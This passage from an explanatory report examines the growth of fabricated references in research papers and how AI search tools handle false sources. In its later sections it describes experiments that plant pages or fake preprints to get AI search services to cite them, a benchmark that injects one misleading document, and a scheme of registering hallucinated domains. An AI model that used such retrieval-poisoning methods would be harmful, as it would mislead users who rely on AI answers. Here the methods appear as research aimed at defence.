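In the Google Scholar step, Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as valid if the search returned a matching record, or if there was consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title. The second condition covers real works that are not online, such as an old, widely cited book. But it would probably also cover "Education governance and datafication", with its 43 citations, and the phantom article with almost 400.

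The rule makes the estimate too low, and it leaves out the invented references that a web search is most likely to find because they appear on many pages. It probably misses more of them over time. Zhao and colleagues themselves found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Once enough papers repeat an invented title, the rule counts it as real. This is acceptable for a cautious estimate, but a citation checker that used the rule would approve the most widespread fakes.

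### The audit of biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second large audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

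The audit covered nearly 2.5 million papers and flagged 4,046 references as fabricated. According to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces part of the letter, three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The check did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

The audit by Topaz and colleagues may have missed most of the fabricated references in the medical papers it checked. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* reports that the audit covered only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23% of the total. An invented paper should not have such a number unless a person or program attached one by mistake.

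Both audits used PubMed Central, so their rates can be roughly compared. The highest rate in the letter was about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 is about 20 times as high. The PubMed numbers probably explain much of the gap, but the higher estimate could also include some matching errors that became more common after 2022. Both audits found a steep rise, and that finding is more reliable than either rate.

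### False references stay where a search can find them

Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. Tools can detect fake references, but they help only if someone runs them and then corrects the paper.

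A model also cannot easily dismiss the papers that cite false sources as junk. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1. Most false references therefore appear among many real ones. Confirming that an author exists and works in the field is little help, because false references often name real people. Where Zhao and colleagues could link a name to a profile, that person had on average 69% more publications than authors named in comparable genuine references.

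None of this shows how the false references arose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their growth sped up in mid-2024 because AI tools had begun to search the web and generate citations from what they found. That is possible, but the papers do not record which tool an author used, and more people using models without search would also produce a rise. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause either. According to Practical Neurology, the possibilities they named include paper mills and deliberate misconduct.

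A reader can rarely tell from a false reference in print whether a model searched for it, and can almost never tell whether the search was a fallback. Searches that correctly ended in "not found" don't appear in the literature. The published cases therefore can't be used to calculate an error rate for searching models, but they do show how much false material such a search may encounter.

### Requests for things that do not exist

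Librarians receive requests for invented sources. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Only some of those questions contain invented sources, and it is unclear how the library recognised which questions came from ChatGPT.

Library staff found unique documents harder to deal with than published works. A published article should appear in its journal's contents list, so its absence there is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. A letter in an archive may exist only as a single uncatalogued copy, and the library's Sarah Falls said it was "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library planned to ask people to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and to limit the time its staff spend on verification.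 A person who takes over after a failed fallback search has the same difficulty and needs to know where the reference came from.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a large historical archive, warns in its *Important notice* of invented catalogue numbers and platforms that never existed. The notice goes too far in stating that AI tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists, since gpt-5-mini reported finding no match in 33 of its 63 failures on the puzzles described earlier.

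### Planted pages

People can also put false sources on the web deliberately. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested this in April 2026. They wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion, and posted them on nine public platforms where ordinary users can publish. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. For a week, they asked ten AI search services about the topics.

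| Topic | Services that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating their content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages include only answers from the day a service first cited an article on that topic, so they leave out services that never did. DeepSeek never cited any of the articles. Across all services over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated its content.

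The opinion topic probably did worst because the web already had plenty of other material on it. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated this cause, because the topics differed in other ways. They then tried ten more invented topics, with three posts on each. One never appeared in any answer, and the other nine each appeared on three to eight services. When the researchers deleted the original articles after eleven days, citations fell, but some services kept citing the missing pages until the test ended four days later.

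Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a single planted page can be enough to influence a model's answers. They chose 56 topics with little reliable coverage, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when it was on one of the more visible sites. Only about 27% of the answers that cited or used a planted page carried a warning. Sceptical wording in the question helped only slightly.

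A fallback search has the same weakness, because almost nothing on the web matches the title of an obscure paper. A complete but false article posted under the nitrate paper's title, authors and year would pass all three checks described in the previous section. To catch it, the program would have to check where the file came from, for instance the journal's own site or a university's repository. Few people would have a reason to forge a study of wells, but a company might have a reason to forge a study of its product. There is already a market for influencing AI answers. *GEOHunter* (2026) attributes between 4.5% and 20% of the pages cited by the assistants it studied to a single network of paid content, depending on how strictly one counts. Those pages are promotional but not necessarily forgeries.

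A false document can also be the one the program was looking for. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues posted two fake preprints about an invented eye condition, "bixonimania", to test whether AI systems would repeat their claims. One preprint stated that the whole paper was made up. ThePrint reports that within weeks Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity were describing the condition as real. According to NDTV's *Researchers Invented a Fake Eye Condition*, a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited the preprints. If a fallback search for that citation returned one of them, it would have found the right document. The support check might pass too, since the false claims about the condition do appear in the preprint.

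### One misleading document among true ones

*DRNOISE* (2026) measures what happens when a search finds both true and false evidence. A model can solve each of its 100 tasks by combining several records. In one task, the model must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The researchers ran every task twice, the second time with one extra document that directly stated a wrong answer.

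Four of the five models got 82% to 96% of the tasks right without the extra document and 1% to 26% with it. The fifth model did poorly even without it. GPT-5.4 found at least one of the true records in every run, but it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It seems to have often stopped once it had a direct answer.

With the false document present, a general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, but the researchers wrote those instructions knowing what the trap was. Among tasks it had previously solved, the model adopted the false claim in 84% when it came from a trade publication and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post.

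A model checking an invented reference faces a similar choice. A page that cites the paper is a direct claim that it exists, while the evidence against it is scattered. The journal's contents list may show a different article on the cited pages, and the author's list of publications may not include the title. DRNoise deliberately left out any document that stated the true answer, which made its tasks unusually hard. When the researchers replaced some of the records with a direct true report, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. Direct reports that a reference is invented are rare, although Tay's paid version of ChatGPT occasionally found one.

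### Invented addresses that someone registers

A hallucinated URL normally leads to no page, but someone could later publish a false source there. If the model invents a file name on a journal's real site, only the journal can publish a page at that address. If it also invents the domain, or gives a journal's expired one, a stranger could register that domain and publish a page there. The risk would be greater if models gave many users the same invented URL, because an attacker could then predict it.

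Neither planting experiment tested this, so they don't show how often it happens. A liveness check would not help, because the address would open. A safer program would reject any address that did not come from the search results and treat the downloaded file as untrusted. An attacker's page could still appear in the search results once a search engine had indexed it, and an address that was harmless when the program logged it could have a new owner by the time someone opens it again.
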